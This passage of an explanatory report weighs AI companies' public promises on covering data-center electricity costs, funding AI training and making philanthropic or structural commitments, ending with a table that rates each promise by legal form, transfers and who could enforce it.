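Anthropic's promise is the most careful on this point, because the company commits to estimating how much its demand raises prices and covering the increase. But the promise applies to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners, and the company was still looking for ways to deal with the capacity it rents in existing data centers.

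The best protection comes from utility regulators. Since 2025, Ohio has required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Such a rule binds every company, whether or not it has made a pledge.

In December 2025, Michigan's regulator approved 19-year special contracts with a minimum bill for a Stargate site in Saline Township that OpenAI and Oracle plan to use. The customer is an affiliate of the site's developer, so the utility could not simply bill OpenAI if that affiliate failed. The developer had also sued the township for refusing permission for the project, and an enforceable court settlement requires it to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects.

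A contract can still leave the public with part of the risk. Meta agreed to pay for electricity from three new gas plants in Louisiana for 15 years, but the plants could run for 30 years or more. If Meta leaves when the contract ends, other customers may have to pay the remaining costs. Much of the contract is confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it protects those customers.

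These arrangements are too new to show whether companies will cover the full cost. A good test would compare an independent estimate of how much each data center has added to other customers' bills with what the company paid to offset it.

Promises to provide training are easier to keep, partly because companies can count their own products toward the total. Microsoft promised $4 billion over five years from 2025 to schools, colleges and nonprofits, in cash and in AI and cloud services. OpenAI aims to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 through its own courses, but it has not promised that the certificates will lead to jobs.

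Smaller programs with a named partner are easier to check. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised a total of $23 million to an American Federation of Teachers academy that aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. The union would notice if the money stopped. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Claude Corps will give at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. Those grants come to about $4 million of the program's $150 million, and much of the rest presumably pays the fellows.

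### The promises compared

The table applies the same standard to each promise as of December 2026. Share values use Anthropic's IPO price.

| Promise | Legal form | Transferred so far | Who could enforce it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 5% fund | LLC that Anthropic owns | $70.3 billion in shares to the fund; no large grants reported | No outside beneficiary | Not yet due |
| Anthropic's further 2% additions | Board's discretion | None | Nobody, if the board declines | Not yet due |
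| Anthropic's employee match | Written plan; a completed gift once a charity has the shares | About $4.9 billion in shares issued in two batches in 2026 | Charities that own the shares | Kept for shares delivered; the rest not yet due |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | Revocable statement of intent | No large transfer reported | Nobody | Not yet due |
| Zuckerberg and Chan's 99% | Public letter and an LLC he controls | About $7 billion in grants by 2025 | Nobody | Amount not yet due; purpose diluted |
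| DeepMind's independence | Talks that ended without a deal | None | Nobody | No public pledge to judge |
| DeepMind's protein database | Public license | More than 200 million predictions | Users, for data already released | Kept |
| xAI's public benefit status | Nevada corporate charter | No money promised | Shareholders, until xAI dropped it | Abandoned |
| Data centers' electricity costs | Public pledges, with contracts or regulated rates in some places | No reliable total | Utilities and regulators, where binding terms exist | Not yet due |
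| Microsoft's $4 billion for training and education | Public announcement | No independent total | Recipients with signed agreements | Not yet due |
| $23 million for the teachers' academy | Funding for a named partner | No independent total | The union, if its agreement is binding | Not yet due |
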